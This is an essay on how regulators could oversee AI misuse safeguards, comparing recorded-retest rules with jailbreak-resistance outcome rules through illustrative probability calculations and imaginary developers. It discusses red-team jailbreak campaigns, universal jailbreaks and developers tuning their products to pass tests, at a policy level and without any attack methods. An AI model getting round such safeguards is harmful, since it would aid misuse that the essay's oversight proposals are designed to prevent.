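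A regulator can verify process rules more easily than outcome rules if it only has to check that a recorded step took place. Judging whether the step was worth taking requires much the same skill as attacking the product.

### Do outcome rules need less inside access?

A regulator can run an attack from an ordinary account without asking the developer for anything, and the attack doesn't have to be very expensive. FAR.AI's automated random search cost a few thousand dollars for each of the two models it broke. A successful attack gives the regulator evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty.

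Everyone first has to agree on what counts as failure. Coglianese and colleagues compare two ways to regulate plants growing beside a railway. A loose rule says that vegetation must not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, while a tight one says that it must stay at least three feet from the track. A loose rule for safeguards would say that they must prevent "serious help" with a weapon, which would probably lead to an argument like the one over Amazon's report every time somebody found a jailbreak. A tight rule could say that no reusable method may produce useful answers to 75% of a set of requests within 80 hours.

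Under tight rules, companies have an incentive to prepare for the test. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes an innocent case alongside Volkswagen's deliberate cheating. American crash tests once required only dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers built airbags that deployed at speeds suited to that size. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes. Similarly, if a law tested safeguards only against novices, developers could concentrate on clumsy attacks and neglect the professional who needs only one good answer. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* argues more generally that companies can use the freedom these standards give them to satisfy the letter of the law at the expense of its purpose.

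The regulator also has to find skilled attackers and bring them back whenever the safeguards change. It relies on the developer for a full record of those changes and a list of the configurations. An outcome rule therefore reduces the access a regulator needs to carry out the attack, but not the access it needs to learn what to attack and when. One participant in the workshop described by Coglianese and colleagues warned that a government monitoring every company's performance could end up "essentially running everything again".

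### What it takes to be 95% sure

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of the difference in workload. The percentages are assumptions, not estimates of how any real developer behaves.

Suppose a law requires a retest after every change to a safeguard, and a developer skips it for 5% of changes. An inspector checks 59 change records picked at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 59 are in order is *0.95⁵⁹*, or just under 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one skipped retest. At two hours per record, the check would take one person about three weeks.

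Now suppose the law requires a given level of resistance to attack, and the product has a flaw that puts it below that level. If a competent team has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in one campaign, the chance that 13 independent campaigns all miss it is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%. A fourteenth lowers the chance to 4.4%, so the regulator needs 14 campaigns for the same confidence. If each campaign takes two specialists two weeks, testing a single configuration takes 56 weeks of specialist work.

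The sampling figure assumes many changes. If the developer made only 100 changes and skipped five retests, 45 records would be enough. If it made 20 changes and skipped one retest, the inspector would have to read 19 of the 20 records.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector finds a skipped retest | The developer broke the rule at least once | Whether the change weakened the safeguards |
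| All 59 records are in order | The developer probably skipped fewer than 5% of retests, if the records are honest | Whether the retests were any good, and whether some changes are missing from the log |
| A campaign finds the flaw | This configuration fell short on that date | Whether the developer was careless, and whether other products share the flaw |
| All 14 campaigns fail | A flaw this easy to find is probably absent | Harder flaws, and anything the developer changes afterwards |

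A rarer problem needs a larger sample. If the developer skipped 1% of its retests, an inspector who checked 59 records would have only a 45% chance of finding a skipped one, and would need to check 299 for a 95% chance. Forged records also make skipped retests harder to find. If the developer skipped 5% of its retests and forged a record for each, and the inspector recognised half of the forgeries, the chance of catching one in 59 records would fall to about 78%. If the inspector couldn't recognise any of the forgeries, no sample would be large enough.

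The attack figure assumes that the teams have different ideas. Suppose the 20% is an average over two equally common kinds of flaw, one that each team has a 40% chance of finding and one that no team can find because they all trained on the same published techniques. Then 14 campaigns have only about a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and more campaigns by similar teams would barely help. Hiring one team with unusual methods could help more than hiring ten similar ones.

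Even with independent teams, the probability that a product is sound after 14 failures to find a flaw depends on how common such flaws were to begin with, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The chance that this product has a flaw falls to about 4% if half of comparable products have one, but only to about 28% if nine in ten do. The higher starting point may be more realistic for universal jailbreaks, since the AI Security Institute had found them in every system it had tested by December 2025.

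### A developer with good records and a developer with good safeguards

Alder, the first of two imaginary developers, made 400 changes to its safeguards last year and has a complete, honest record of a retest for each. Every retest used the same 500 prompts, which its models learned to refuse long ago. A competent team has an 80% chance of getting past its safeguards in one campaign.

Birch also made 400 changes. A few excellent engineers attacked every new version for days and fixed the flaws they found, but they wrote up only 240 of the retests. A competent team has a 2% chance of breaking Birch's product.

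Alder passes a process rule that requires a recorded retest. An inspector could read all 400 records and find nothing wrong. Birch fails, since a sample of 59 changes would include about 24 with no retest on record. If the regulator fines Birch, its engineers will probably spend less time attacking the product and more time writing reports, the kind of side effect Power described.

An outcome rule gives the opposite verdicts, and a regulator can catch Alder with little testing, since two attack campaigns have a 96% chance of breaking its product. A regulator needs many campaigns only to find a well-hidden flaw or to be confident that there isn't one, so attack testing is much more efficient for identifying bad safeguards than for certifying good ones.

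An outcome rule can also treat Birch unfairly. If the law counts any successful attack as a breach and the regulator runs 14 campaigns, each with a 2% chance of success, Birch has about a 25% chance of failing. The law would have to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand, so that a flaw experts took months to find does not count the same as one found in an afternoon.

The process rule's result for Birch is also partly justified. Without records, nobody outside Birch can tell whether the engineers tested the last 160 changes or why they thought the results were good enough. If two of those engineers left, the testing could get much worse without any visible sign. Attacks show how good Birch's safeguards are today, but records would be better evidence that Birch can maintain them.

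### When the outcome is real-world harm

A law could hold developers responsible for the harm people cause with their models and ignore testing altogether. Such a law comes closest to addressing what the public cares about. It also requires the least checking in advance, because authorities act only after harm has occurred.

Serious misuse is rare, so counting incidents is a slow way to judge safeguards. Suppose a model with good safeguards contributes to a major attack once every 20 years on average, and one with bad safeguards once every five years. A year with no attack would be 95% likely with the good safeguards and 82% likely with the bad ones, so it would barely help a regulator tell them apart. The regulator would need about 15 years without an attack to rule out the bad safeguards with 95% confidence, but developers replace their models within months.

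After an attack, investigators have to find out whether the attacker used a model, which one, and whether its answers helped. The developer holds the logs that could show this, if it kept any. Regulators could instead count smaller incidents, such as accounts banned by the developer for seeking help with weapons, but a developer that monitors carefully would report more of these than one that doesn't look. The National Academies think that data on near misses can help regulators follow trends in high-hazard industries, but warn that such data may be too loosely related to major accidents to support an enforceable limit.

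The developer can also object that much of the harm was outside its control. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its powers by setting limits for salmonella, because the test partly measured contamination that was already in the raw meat when it reached the plant. The number of attacks involving a model similarly depends on how many people want to carry one out and what other tools they have, so misuse could go up in a year when the developer improved its safeguards.

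When an outcome is too rare to measure, regulators have to predict it. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues describe had seen this with nuclear accidents and fires. Predictions need models with many uncertain assumptions, and one participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company sincerely chooses the data and methods that make its plans look safe. The uplift model in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues is one such prediction. A regulator enforcing a limit on expected deaths would spend most of its time checking the developer's reasoning, which fits the National Academies' decision to group safety cases with management-based rules rather than outcome rules.

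Liability may still be worth having, because a developer that may have to pay for harm has a reason to take care even without an inspector's supervision. But this incentive is weakest in the worst cases, when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

### Process duties with surprise attacks

Regulators can combine process rules and outcome rules. The Department of Agriculture required HACCP plans and also ran its own tests of meat for *E. coli* and salmonella. It didn't consider the tests sufficient alone, because inspectors could sample only a little of the meat and some meat had to leave the plant before the laboratory results came back. An AI developer's product is likewise already in use while testers attack it, so the regulator needs some assurance about what the developer did before release.

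For misuse safeguards, the developer could log every change and retest, and the regulator could pick a few entries each quarter and attack the corresponding products without warning. A regulator enforcing outcome rules would then know what to attack. The attacks would also address the main weakness of records, which is that even honest ones may describe useless tests. If Alder records a clean retest on Monday and a team with an ordinary account breaks the same configuration by Friday, the regulator has reason to doubt Alder's other retests too.

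The developer must not learn the date, the accounts or the questions in advance, since it could prepare for any of them. The regulator would therefore need legal authority to open accounts under other names. If the developer banned an account, the testers could continue from another with a time penalty like the one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

This arrangement would catch Alder quickly. Birch would still be breaching its duty to keep records, but the regulator would know that Birch's safeguards were good and could give it three months to improve its records instead of restricting the product. Neither the change log nor the testing would reliably have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, since the log might not mention those platforms and the testers would not have had contractor accounts.

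A narrow technical rule might have done better there. Coglianese and colleagues note that prescribing a design can be preferable when the risk is high and the technology is known to work well. They also note that regulators often combine the two approaches. For example, US rules for some trains require cars that absorb part of a crash's impact and also specify how much they must absorb in a test. A safeguards law could require a biological classifier on every route to a powerful model and separately specify how well it must resist attack. An inspector can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a classifier is running, and software could check this continuously.

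### Who should pay for the attacks

Surprise attacks cost money that regulators may not have. If a campaign costs $100,000, another made-up figure, fourteen campaigns would cost $1.4 million for one configuration. Repeating them after each of ten significant changes in a year would bring the annual bill to $14 million. That is a lot for a new government office, but it is under 3% of revenue for the smallest company that California's main safety duties would cover, and a far smaller share for the largest.

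It therefore seems reasonable to make developers pay, but paying for an audit usually brings control over it. Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors whom a company chooses and pays to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. The regulator then has to determine both whether the company broke the rules and whether the auditor should have noticed. A levy would avoid much of this, because developers would pay into a common fund and the regulator would choose the testers and pay them the same amount whatever they found. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

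*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that the government set the outcomes and license private regulators, which would develop methods for achieving them and oversee the companies. Officials would then not have to design red-teaming procedures in a field that changes every few months. But the government would still need enough expertise to judge the results each private regulator achieved, and it would have to be willing to revoke a licence. If only two or three organisations could do the work, revoking one's licence might leave half the industry unsupervised, and the others would know that the government had reason to hesitate.

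Paying for more campaigns won't help much if the testers are unskilled. A defective product survives 14 campaigns only 4.4% of the time if each team has a 20% chance of finding the flaw, but 49% of the time if each team has a 5% chance. The report would list 14 failed campaigns in either case. A regulator could estimate a team's skill by having it test an old version of a product with a known flaw, without telling the team what the flaw is. Teams that regularly missed such flaws would lose their place on the list.

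### Who has to prove what

Both kinds of rule leave some uncertainty, and the law has to determine who bears the consequences. Workshop participants asked who "owns" the uncertainty, and whether a company should count as innocent until the government proves a danger.

Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the choice between process rules and outcome rules. Suppose a product has a flaw that each testing team has a 20% chance of finding. If the regulator must prove a breach and has money for only three campaigns, it will find the flaw 49% of the time, and the developer can keep selling the product the other 51% of the time. If the developer must instead present 14 campaigns in which qualified teams found no flaw, and each team has the same 20% chance, the product gets through only 4.4% of the time.

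Moving the burden of proof onto the developer, which has the most information, also gives it a reason to produce that information. A developer that has to demonstrate that its retests work no longer benefits from keeping vague records, and Birch would have a commercial reason to write up the other 160.

Under this approach, a developer that pays for 20 campaigns could report only the 14 that failed, so it would have to register each campaign with the regulator before starting it. A careful company must also be able to meet the standard. A law that demanded proof that no universal jailbreak exists would effectively ban powerful models or lead officials to accept weak evidence as proof. Even a standard limited to a specified attacker and amount of time would be expensive for small companies to meet, which could leave the market to the largest developers.

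Like any rule that requires a full retest after every change, this one would also cause delay. The burden of proof could instead depend on the change and on the company's record. Coglianese and Crum suggest stricter requirements for systems that have caused trouble, such as more frequent monitoring or official approval of the company's plan. Under such a rule, a developer could release ordinary updates after its own retest, and the regulator would have to prove any breach. After a successful surprise attack, the developer would have to show that its repair worked before loosening that safeguard again.

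Regulators could also let developers earn more freedom through equivalency clauses. Some rules that prescribe a method include such a clause, which lets a company use another method if it can show that the results are at least as good. Birch could use one to replace the standard retest with attacks by its own engineers, provided that it paid for outside campaigns to show that those attacks worked as well as the retest. Alder could apply too, but it would first have to let independent teams attack its product.
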